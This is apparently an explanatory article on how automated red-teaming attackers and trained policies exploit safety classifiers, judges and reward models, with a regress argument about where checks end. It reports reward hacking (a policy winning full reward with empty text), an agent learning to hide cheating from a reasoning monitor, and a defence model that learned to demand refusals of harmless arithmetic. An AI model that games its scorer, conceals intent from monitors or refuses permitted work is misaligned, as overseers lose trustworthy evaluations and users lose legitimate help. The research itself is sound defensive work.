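# When the Safety Scorer Can Be Attacked: Hardening Judges and Reward Models, and Where the Chain of Checks Ends

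## How an attacker comes to fool the scorer, and why this starts a regress

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, test them for harmful behaviour before and after release. Much of this work is red teaming, in which someone acts as an attacker and tries to get the model to produce abuse, private data or, at worst, instructions for a weapon. Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers also use programs to write attacks. They then need a program to decide which of the thousands of attacks worked.

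That deciding program is a safety scorer. Some are classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "offensive" and "not offensive". Others are judges, which are language models that give verdicts according to written instructions. Developers also use reward models, which learn from people's preferences to give each output a numerical score. They then train another model to produce outputs that score higher.

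All of these scorers make mistakes. In most uses of machine learning a small error rate is tolerable because nothing is searching for the errors. Here, an attacking program is searching for them, or a model in training is, because the attacker gets credit for every verdict of "harmful" and the model for every good score, whether or not the verdict is right. Developers can harden the scorer by training it on the cases it got wrong, but a person or another program has to identify those cases, and that judgment can also be wrong. How much trust automated safety results deserve depends a good deal on where this chain of checks stops.

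### Attacker, defender and scorer

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) splits automated red teaming into three stages. The attacker, itself a language model, writes test inputs $x$. The defender, the model under test, answers each one with an output $y$. The scorer, a classifier $r(x,y)$, then picks out the inputs that led to harmful answers. In the paper, the defender was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and the scorer was a much smaller version of Gopher fine-tuned to recognise offensive replies.

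The attacker first generated half a million questions from a one-line prompt, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that shifts a model towards outputs with higher reward. They computed the reward from the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive. The most aggressive version of the attacker raised the share of flagged replies above 40%. About 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

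In this experiment, the classifier supplied the attacker's reward during training and also counted its successes afterwards. So we can't tell from the 40% figure how many questions drew offensive replies and how many drew replies the classifier misread. The "invisible" questions look like a real weakness in the chatbot, but someone has to read them to see that. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate. Where false alarms are common, they recommended that other classifiers or human annotators validate what the first one flags, which already adds a second scorer.

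### Training a model against a reward model

In the other common arrangement, the scorer's output trains the defender. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the method's two formulas step by step.

People see two replies to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Call the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, gives every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the chance that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$, and the chance becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model $r_\theta$ learns its scores by minimising the negative logarithm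 of the probability that it gives to the choice people made:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies get equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen reply scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The loss depends only on this difference, so the score has no fixed zero, and a score of 7 does not mean "safe". The loss also covers only replies that somebody compared, so the score for any other kind of text is an extrapolation.

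Developers then train a policy $\pi$, the model whose behaviour they want to improve, to raise the score while staying near its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies. The second is a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches its starting point and grows as the policy gives more replies that the starting model would rarely have given. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Perez and colleagues put the same kind of penalty on their attacker, and the version that settled on "invisible" had the lightest penalty they tried.

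The policy that maximises this objective gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the reward model scores one bad reply one point too high. At $\beta = 1$, the error multiplies that reply's odds relative to any correctly scored reply by about 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A good reply that deserves its extra point gets the same boost, so the penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not distinguish deserved points from scoring errors.

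*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the difference between an output's true value and its score. In this account, reward hacking happens when training makes outputs with higher scores but lower true value more likely. Early in training, score and quality tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then leads the policy to produce kinds of text that were rare in the scorer's training data, where higher scores no longer go with higher quality.

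### Two directions of exploitation

An attacker benefits when the scorer labels an output harmful, so it gains from false positives, which are harmless outputs labeled harmful. A defender or policy gains from false negatives, which are harmful outputs that pass, because it benefits from favorable verdicts.

The scorer's false positives inflate the attack success rate, and developers who then train the defender on those "successes" teach it to avoid harmless things. Human attackers may also be tempted to fool the scorer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, attack methods that get a protected model to answer many forbidden questions. The top reward was \$35,000. Each additional response with at least 75% of the detail of an unprotected model's answer, graded against a rubric, multiplied the payment by 1.05. The organisers also rewrote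 the definition of a universal jailbreak to stress detailed, actionable responses. Under a looser definition, a vague answer that only sounded dangerous might have earned the same money.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) reports that language models trained on human feedback often produce text that the reward function scores very highly and human raters score badly. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which a policy was trained to solve mathematics problems while a judge compared its answers to reference solutions. By step 167 the policy was producing strings of broken programming identifiers, and the judge approved one of them after hallucinating that it contained the correct number. From step 169 the policy output empty text and received full reward.

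A hardened judge reduced the average number of wrong approvals per run from 655 to 42, over ten runs. Those that remained read like ordinary mathematics with a mistake in it, such as an angle placed in the wrong quadrant, which a person skimming the log would catch far less easily than an empty string. The experimenters knew which approvals were wrong because mathematics problems come with an answer key, but there is no answer key for harmfulness.

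Perez and colleagues considered false negatives the worse problem because a reviewer can throw out a false alarm but never sees a missed failure. Lowering the threshold for "harmful" catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, which are what an attacker wants.

### How search magnifies a small error rate

If a scorer with a false positive rate of 1% judges 500 independent harmless outputs, it will flag at least one with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, about 99.3%, and will flag five on average. An attacker that keeps only its best result will therefore almost certainly report a success against a defender whose outputs were all harmless.

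An attacker can offset a more accurate scorer by generating more outputs. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one false flag in 500 outputs drops to about 39%, but it is back to 99.3% at roughly 5,000 outputs, and automated attackers generate far more than that. On half a million outputs, nearly all of them harmless, a 1% rate would produce just under 5,000 false flags. If the 2022 classifier had that rate (an assumption for illustration, since the true rate may have been higher or lower), about a quarter of its 18,444 hits would have been mistakes.

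Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because real scorers' errors cluster around particular phrases and formats. Blind sampling could therefore miss a cluster altogether. But an attacker that learns needs only one lucky hit to produce more of the same, as the run of "invisible" questions shows, so the overall error rate matters less than whether the attacker can reach any cluster.

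### The adversarial reward function

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, described a learning system as an adversary of its own reward function. The system searches for ways to score well, while the reward function is static and cannot respond. The agenda suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that would search for situations that the system rated high in reward but a human would label low. It added that this checking agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks. It did not define this sense, but a later theorem about safety filters with less computing power than the models they guard makes one version of it precise.

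So the proposal already relied on the human label and the checker's greater power, without a check on either. The same list of remedies included combining several reward functions, with the warning that some bad behaviour might fool all of them. It also included adversarial training of learned scorers, which could address only some of the ways to cheat.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argued that better reward models could in principle solve the problem, but said that whether they could do so in practice was possibly the approach's greatest weakness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) then supported the pessimistic view with a proof. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Over the set of all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy that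 ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Each reward function is therefore a direction in the space of those frequencies, and unless two directions coincide, some change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

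The theorem proves that such a step exists, but not that training will find it. A penalised policy that starts from a sensible model explores only a small part of the space. Hardening can therefore still be worthwhile, though it makes the scorer harder to exploit only from the policy's starting point.

### The regress, step by step

1. A scorer decides which outputs are harmful, and an attacker or policy searches for outputs on which it errs.
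2. To harden the scorer, developers need a collection of cases in which the search fooled it.
3. Picking out those cases takes a second judgment about what was really harmful.
4. If a program makes the second judgment, that program has errors of its own. Cases that exploit them enter the collection under the wrong label, and a search that gets credit from the second program will look for them.
5. The second judgment therefore needs a third to check it, and steps 2 to 4 apply again.
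6. The chain goes on until somebody trusts a judgment without checking it further. That place is the stopping point.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) shows the first few levels of this regress in ordinary research practice. The scorers there are verifiers, programs that test whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, and attacking agents try to pass them by cheating. On 77 tasks, hardening the verifiers cut the share of attacks that passed by 22.5 percentage points. But an agent told to cheat sometimes solves the task legitimately, and the verifier is right to pass it. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each attempt and decide whether it was a real exploit. Counting only the attempts it judged to be real exploits, the reduction was 18.8 points. The same model marked five solutions by a non-attacking agent as illegitimate.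 The researchers read these five themselves and found one flag wrong and the other four cases borderline, so even human review did not give a clear answer for most of them. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

Step 4 also has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues describe work in which a monitor that read a coding agent's written reasoning detected cheating better than one that saw only its actions. When the experimenters made the monitor part of the training signal, the agent could learn to keep cheating without revealing its intention in its reasoning. After a scorer is repaired, the policy trains against the repaired version and adapts to it.

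### When a regress does harm

An infinite regress is a series in which every member leads to another. Some regresses are harmless, such as the whole numbers, each of which has a successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates the harmful sort with a loan. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has sugar and nobody has any less, but the loans don't account for where the sugar came from, because every lender had to borrow it first.

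The two sorts of regress differ in whether each member can have the property in question only if the next member has it first. The encyclopedia, following the philosopher Bob Hale, calls an explanation transmissive if it works that way. If the only reason to believe a scorer is that a judge has approved its verdicts, and the only reason to believe the judge is that another judge has approved it, then no level is justified until the next one is, and an endless chain supplies no justification. If instead the scorer did well on a sample of human labels, and a judge catches some of the remaining errors, then removing the judge would make the scorer's verdicts less certain, but the human labels would still support them. Further levels of that kind only add assurance. *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?* (Nolan, 2001) argues that some regresses are objectionable only when their overall drawbacks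 outweigh their benefits, and in the harmless case the choice does depend on whether the added assurance justifies another level.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) classes all judging of models by models as harmful. It argues that the judgment and the thing judged are of the same kind, so the justification is circular, and neither a better model nor calibration can fix that. This is convincing if the judge's only support comes from other models. But according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers typically test judges against human judgments, which come from outside the circle. These tests can still miss attacks, because human labels on ordinary outputs provide little evidence about how the judge scores the strange outputs an attacker finds.

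There is also a quantitative answer to how much the far end of a chain matters. In Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, each claim is only probable given the next. Applied to scorers, let $\alpha$ be the chance that a verdict is right if the check above it is right, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the penalty above) the chance that it is right if that check is wrong. The verdict $q$, with a check $A_1$ above it, is then right with probability

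$$P(q) = \beta + (\alpha - \beta)\,P(A_1)$$

The same formula gives $P(A_1)$ in terms of the next check up, and so on. After $n$ substitutions, the only unknown left is the reliability of the last check, which is multiplied by $(\alpha-\beta)^{n+1}$. This factor shrinks towards zero as the chain grows, so $P(q)$ approaches $\beta/(1-\alpha+\beta)$ however reliable the last check is. With $\alpha = 0.99$ and $\beta = 0.04$, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg use in an example about bacteria, the probabilities are as follows.

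| Checks between the verdict and the last check | Last check right with probability 0.70 | Last check right with probability 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.710 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.743 | 0.885 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.811 |
| 100 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| no end | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The last check loses its influence in this way unless the links quickly become nearly perfect, with $1-\alpha$ and $\beta$ both shrinking towards zero faster than $1/n$ as one moves up the chain. When it does lose its influence, a person can stop at the level whose contribution has become too small to matter, and give that as the reason.

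Safety scorers fit this picture imperfectly. Atkinson and Peijnenburg take $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as given, but for a scorer someone has to measure them, using labels that people already trust. An attacker can also change them by looking for cases where the check is sound but the verdict below it is wrong. The chain may also settle on a poor value, as in the right-hand column, where each added level makes the verdict less reliable.

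### Ways the chain can end

The ancient sceptics held that someone who must give a reason for every reason can only go on forever, stop somewhere, or argue in a circle. The options are a little different for scorers, because people build them for a purpose and attackers have limited budgets.

- Somebody trusts one judgment outright. It may be a human label, a larger model's verdict or the output of a program that tests a plain fact. Everything above it is then as good as that judgment is on the cases an attacker produces, and Rainbow Teaming, an automated search for varied attack prompts, ran into prompts that exploited the judge it relied on.
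- Several scorers check one another, and none has the last word. Agreement is evidence to the extent that their mistakes differ. If they learned from the same data, one output may fool them all.
- Further levels stop making a difference. This gives a reasoned place to stop if somebody has measured the error rates at each level and they hold up under attack.
- Fooling the scorer comes to cost more than it gains. Here errors remain, and the defence consists in making them expensive to find. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) has a judge sort attacks on verifiers into categories, one of them for attackers that were genuinely searching for an exploit when they ran out of time or turns. An attack in that category may have been a few turns short of working, so this kind of stop lasts only until someone turns up with a larger budget.

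## Rainbow Teaming: attacks that fooled the judge, and the switch to comparisons

Rainbow Teaming is a program that searches for prompts that jailbreak a language model. Its first version used a classifier to score the answers, and the search fooled the classifier as well as the model under attack. The developers then replaced the score with a comparison, in which a judge reads two responses and picks the less safe one. A later experiment suggests that this change helps considerably, but there is some doubt about why.

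### How the search works

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, organise the search around a grid. One side lists ten categories of risk, such as criminal planning or self-harm, and the other lists ten styles of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt so far for its combination. In every round, the program goes through four steps:

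1. It picks a prompt at random from the grid, and a cell to write a new prompt for. It favours cells whose current prompts look weak.
2. A language model rewrites the old prompt to fit the new cell's risk category and then its attack style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The defender answers the new prompt.
4. A scorer decides whether the new prompt worked better than the one already in the cell, and the program keeps the winner.

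A false positive in step 4 does more damage here than in a one-off test because the bad prompt stays in its cell, and the program can use it in later rounds as the starting point for prompts in other cells.

This is roughly what happened in the first version. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about AI systems that found unintended solutions, includes an account by Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the developers. The scorer was a classifier that labelled responses safe or unsafe, and the search tried to raise the probability it gave to "unsafe". Some prompts did this by jailbreaking the defender. Others drew safe responses that the classifier labelled unsafe, and the grid filled up with prompts that didn't work. Samvelyan attributes this to the rewriting, which he says produced text so unlike either model's training data that it confused both. He says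 the comparison judge resisted this better, but gives no figures.

The switch may have changed two things at once. The new judge compares only the defender's responses and ignores the prompts. If the old classifier also read the prompts, as Samvelyan's explanation suggests, then the switch also removed the attacker's own text from the scorer's input. Removing that text can be enough to fix a scorer, even without comparisons. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called ACES, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments to trivial code that said it needed advanced skills, and the second copied those claims into its labels. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code.

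### Why a comparison may be harder to fool

Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for preferring comparisons, and report that an experiment with different kinds of scorer supports both. First, language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one. Second, a score has a ceiling. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a harmless response a 0.99 probability of being unsafe. A later prompt that draws real instructions for a crime might score 0.97, and the program would discard it. To keep the harmless response, a judge comparing the two would have to rate it as worse than the real instructions, which is a bigger mistake than calling it unsafe on its own. A false positive can still enter the grid, but a real jailbreak found later for the same cell will probably replace it.

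A comparison also cancels some errors. Write the judge's score for a response $y$ as

$$s(y) = h(y) + b + e(y)$$

where $h(y)$ is how harmful the response really is, $b$ is an error that comes from the topic or the setting, and $e(y)$ is an error that comes from the particular response. If two responses share a topic, then

$$s(y_1) - s(y_2) = h(y_1) - h(y_2) + e(y_1) - e(y_2)$$

and $b$ has dropped out. An attacker gains nothing from a topic that makes everything sound alarming. But an attacker who finds a phrase or format that triggers $e(y)$ keeps the whole gain, and policies in later experiments did learn to fool comparison judges.

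Rainbow Teaming also runs each comparison several times, swaps the order of the responses and takes a majority vote. Swapping deals with judges that favour whichever response comes first. Voting reduces random mistakes. If a judge is right 70% of the time, independently on each vote, the majority of three votes is right 78% of the time. Voting doesn't help when a response triggers the same mistake on every vote.

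### Who checked the new judge

The developers counted successes with a specially prompted GPT-4 and with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, rather than with the comparison judge. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the grid as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less guarded models.

To justify these counts, Samvelyan and colleagues had people label 100 pairs of prompts and responses. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while the people agreed with each other 83% of the time. The chain of checks ends with these labels, which is reasonable for ordinary cases. When people disagree on one label in six, their labels can't be used to show that a scorer with similar agreement is much worse than a person. The sample is also small, so gaps of two or five points could easily be chance.

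Other results in the same paper make the counts look less reliable. When Llama 2-chat 7B had a system prompt (standing instructions) that stressed safety, the attack success rate was 51% as judged by GPT-4 and 74% as judged by Llama Guard. Llama Guard's rate should have been the lower one, because it counted a response only if it violated the risk category of its cell. Llama Guard was also not fully independent of the search, since its probabilities still guided the choice of cells in step 1, though this may have nothing to do with the gap. The disagreement was proportionally much larger on JailbreakBench, a list of 100 specific harmful behaviours. Out of the same 1,000 prompts, the benchmark's own classifier counted 8 jailbreaks and Llama Guard counted 66.

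The clearest evidence of false positives comes from a version of the search that looked for help with cyberattacks. It used a yes-or-no judge from the CyberSecEval benchmark, which was also used to measure the final attack success rate, 100% against all four defenders. Human experts who reviewed one run put the rates at 94%, 92%, 80% and 80%. A yes-or-no verdict also gives the search no way to prefer a better prompt once one has earned a "yes". Samvelyan and colleagues concluded that the field needed a better cybersecurity scorer.

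### AdvGame: a test with a defender that learns too

In Rainbow Teaming, the defender stays fixed during the search. When the defender is also being trained, it can learn to exploit the judge's false negatives. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) tested comparison against single scoring in this setting, using their system AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender at the same time.

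The attacker receives a request labeled harmful or benign and rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten version, and should comply if the original request was benign and deflect if it was harmful. Deflecting means engaging with the user and offering safe, related information without fulfilling the request.

An earlier system, Self-RedTeam, used one model as both attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues keep two separate models because they argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is already unsafe as a defender.

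The attacker could cheat by changing the subject, for example by turning a request for a weapon into a request for a cake recipe, which the defender would answer. AdvGame therefore uses a judge to check whether the rewritten prompt keeps the intent of the original. An unfaithful prompt always loses to a faithful one, regardless of the defender's response. This judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on one prompt at a time, so the comparisons still depend on the kind of verdict they were meant to replace.

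AdvGame rewards the attacker by swapping the defender's criteria, giving it credit for compliance on a harmful request and for deflection on a benign one. The attacker therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. If the attacker's reward were the defender's with the sign reversed, it would learn to confuse the defender into producing gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. The defender would then get little practice against real jailbreaks.

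In each round, the attacker writes two versions of the request, and the defender answers each faithful version twice. The judge picks the better response to each version. It then compares the two chosen responses by the attacker's criterion to decide which version was the better attack.

Both models then learn from the winners and losers alone, by a method called direct preference optimisation. It starts from the earlier formula for the best penalised policy, with $R$ as the reward that the judge's choices imply. Dividing the probabilities of two replies and taking logarithms gives

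$$R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. Training can then minimise the Bradley-Terry loss with the right-hand side as the difference in scores. The judge never has to supply a reward on an absolute scale.

### What happened without the comparison

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the defender based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. GPT-4o, which was not used in the training, judged the responses. All three benchmarks consist of jailbreak prompts.

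| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame with comparisons | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame with single scoring | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame with an attacker that doesn't improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Single scoring tripled the attack success rate on HarmBench and more than tripled it on WildJailbreak, though the defender was still much safer than the original model. The defender also became less useful, with its score on ArenaHard, a general benchmark, dropping from 61.3 to 56.3. Going back to single scoring did more harm than stopping the attacker from improving. But the way AdvGame generates its training text mattered more than the judge. It normally uses a running average of each model's recent versions, and without that average the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 49.5%.

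The two kinds of judging differed less than their names suggest, since both runs trained on winners and losers. In the single-scoring run, the judge graded each response separately, and the program took the one with the higher grade as the winner. In the sample instructions for the comparison run, the judge also grades each response from 0 to 10, but only after reading both. The improvement seems to come from reading the two together, since both kinds of judging had the same scale and ceiling.

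During training, single scoring looked better than comparisons because both attacker and defender had higher validation rewards. A developer who relied on those rewards would have chosen the less safe defender. Paulus and colleagues point out that the two sets of rewards can't be compared because they came from different judges. Rewards also rose when they replaced the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one, which they read as a possible sign of reward hacking.

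Reward hacking is a plausible explanation, but there are others. Even if no model exploits the judge, a lenient judge gives higher rewards, and a judge that makes more random mistakes trains a worse defender. Paulus and colleagues do not describe specific tricks the models used on the single-scoring judge. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons trained a safer defender here, but weaker evidence that they did so by preventing reward hacking.

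The advantage also depended on the training method. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses numerical scores directly, comparisons made the defender safer but noticeably less useful. The researchers used single scoring for their main GRPO results. They don't claim comparisons are always better, and they suggest better reward models might solve part of the problem.

### An equilibrium that takes the judge as given

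Paulus and colleagues also argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the defender has exactly one best policy for each prompt, whoever wrote it. Against that defender, the attacker has exactly one best policy for each request. The argument assumes that a policy can set the probability of every response separately, which a neural network can't do. It also assumes that the best defender knows the original request, while the real defender has to guess it from the rewritten version.

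The larger gap is that "best" means best according to the judge. Suppose two responses are equally good, but the judge prefers one 73% of the time because of a certain phrase, a scoring error of one point. AdvGame sets $\beta$ at 0.1, so at equilibrium this error multiplies the favoured response's odds by about 22,000, as in the earlier example. The same would happen if the phrase made a harmful response pass as a deflection. The equilibrium attacker also tends to choose prompts that lead to responses the judge misscores in the attacker's favour.

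Real training runs probably stay far from this point, since each stopped after 1,000 steps or 48 hours. The existence of an equilibrium is also no evidence that the defender there is safe. Showing that would require a bound on how wrong the judge can be on the responses two optimised players would produce, and the argument doesn't include one.

### EvoSafety: rising reward, vanishing intent

AdvGame had its faithfulness check from the start. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without one. Their system, EvoSafety, trains an attacker that draws on a library of known jailbreak techniques. It also trains a small defence model that writes a short safety instruction to put before each prompt. The model that answers the prompts stays fixed. A safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, rates each answer as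 safe, controversial or unsafe, and the attacker receives a reward of 0, ½ or 1 respectively.

When this rating was the attacker's only reward, the reward kept rising during training while the prompts lost the intent of the original requests. In one case, the original request was for a social security number, but the attacker's final prompt contained only rules for formatting a response. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the classifier, which gave high ratings even when the prompts did not reliably produce harmful answers. Rainbow Teaming's first version had failed in much the same way.

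Their remedy is a gate on the reward:

$$R = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sim}(a, r) > \tau\big] \cdot R_{\text{judge}}$$

The attacker gets the classifier's rating only if its prompt $a$ is similar enough in meaning to the request $r$, and otherwise gets nothing. A separate model turns each text into a vector, and similarity measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Earlier systems compared the request with the answer, which is closer to what matters but requires running the answering model first.

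The gate is another scorer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They show that, under a simplifying assumption, the expected similarity between request and answer depends linearly on the numbers that represent the prompt, but the direction may differ from the one the gate measures. They therefore call the gate a candidate that takes little compute rather than a guaranteed substitute, and rely on an observed correlation between that similarity and the one the gate measures. An attacker in training might find exceptions, such as a prompt that closely repeats the request but still draws a harmless answer that the classifier flags.

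When the researchers trained the defence model only on attacks, it too learned a shortcut, which was to call for a refusal whatever the prompt said. One of its warnings led Llama 3.1 70B to refuse a school arithmetic problem about children following an ice cream truck. The researchers removed the incentive to always call for refusal by mixing in harmless problems with known answers, much as AdvGame does with benign requests.

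To check whether the attacker had overfit to Qwen3Guard, Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge the final attacks. The average success rate over five models was 92.8% according to Qwen3Guard and 86.3% according to GPT-4.1. For attacks on GPT-5.1, the gap was much wider, at 80.5% and 59.5%. Overfitting may not explain this gap, because GPT-4.1 seems to count fewer attacks as successful in general. The average rate for ActorAttack, a method older than Qwen3Guard, dropped even further, from 75.4% to 40.9%. Finding out which judge is more accurate would take human labels.

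## An audit of safety judges against 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of jailbreak attacks and found that the judges often did little better than guessing. This result depends on which outputs people labelled and how reliable their labels are.

### How the audit worked

Schwinn and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that also supplies a classifier for scoring answers. They used five attack methods on four open models: two versions of Gemma 3 (1 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. People rated the answers on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to "harmful" and "harmless" for most comparisons.

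Developers usually validate a judge on one collection of answers and then use it on another. Schwinn and colleagues describe three distribution shifts, or ways the second collection can differ from the first. An attack shift occurs because attacks distort the text a model produces. A model shift occurs because each model has its own writing style. A data shift occurs because some harms are harder to recognise, so a judge may catch explicit violence but miss subtle propaganda.

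The combined effect of these shifts is hard to predict. When the attacker simply asked for the harmful content, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama's answers and 58% of the larger Gemma's. Guessing would have given 50%, because the researchers balanced this part of the data (2,746 answers) so that every pairing of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

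A judge can score badly because its threshold for "harmful" is in the wrong place, which would be easy to fix. To test for this, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold. A perfect judge gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. On Llama's answers, a judge called JailJudge got between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it reliable there. Averaging the scores of several judges didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

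### How repeated sampling inflates the success rate

One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, makes many random changes to a request, for example to its spelling, and samples an answer each time. Evaluators normally count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so a single false positive can make a failed attack count as a success. Although the method doesn't target the judge, each new sample adds another chance of a false positive, as in the earlier example of a scorer with a 1% error rate.

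Schwinn and colleagues corrected for this with the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{ASR}_{\text{reported}} \times \text{precision}$$

Suppose a sampling attack gets a flagged answer for 90 requests out of 100, and people find that 20% of its flagged answers are harmful, so its corrected success rate is 18%. Another attack gets a flagged answer for only 50 requests, but 60% of its flagged answers are harmful, so its corrected rate is 30% and it is the better attack. A similar reversal happened in the audit's leading example, where Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before the correction and the lowest after it.

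The correction requires a separate precision for each attack. A single precision for the judge would shrink every attack's rate by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged.

It also assumes one flagged answer per request. If a request has $k$ flagged answers, each harmful with probability $p$ independently of the others, at least one is harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 0.2$, that probability is 67% for five flagged answers. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

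That helps less if the false positives cluster on particular requests, and another audit suggests that they do. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used a form of Best-of-N that adds random noise to the model's numerical representation of the request. Two judges scored the four million answers that this produced from a small Qwen model. A blind human audit of 500 answers implied that only 14% of those flagged by one judge, Granite Guardian, were harmful. For the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, the auditors found 2 harmful answers among 97 that Granite alone had flagged. At that rate, five flagged answers would include a harmful one only about 10% of the time, so repeated sampling is most misleading on the requests where the model is safest.

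### When the judges agree

A cheaper check would be to ask several judges and trust them when they agree. Schwinn and colleagues define an agreement score for this purpose. If a fraction $p$ of the judges call an answer harmful, the score is

$$S = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

with $0\log_2 0$ taken as zero. Four judges who all agree get 1, a three-to-one split gets 0.19 and an even split gets 0. The score is the same whether a unanimous verdict is right or wrong, so it's only useful if agreement tends to go with accuracy. In the audit it didn't do so reliably. For several behaviours the judges were almost unanimous and still consistently contradicted the human labels.

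The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on the answers that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges made independent mistakes, each judge's accuracy on these answers should have matched its overall accuracy. For three of the four judges, it fell from between 51% and 59% overall to between 17% and 30%. This is strong evidence that the judges err together, a problem that also affects ensembles of reward models. Some of the fall may instead come from errors in the human labels, since a label that every judge contradicts might itself be wrong. Schwinn and colleagues collected 971 answers on which at most one judge was right, and having people label those again would help to separate the two explanations.

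Biroli's results are more favorable to requiring agreement between judges. People found 88% of the answers flagged by both judges harmful, compared with 79% of all the answers flagged by the HarmBench classifier. But requiring agreement discarded most of the real jailbreaks, because both judges flagged only about 15% of the harmful answers that at least one had caught.

### What "near chance" means for a selected sample

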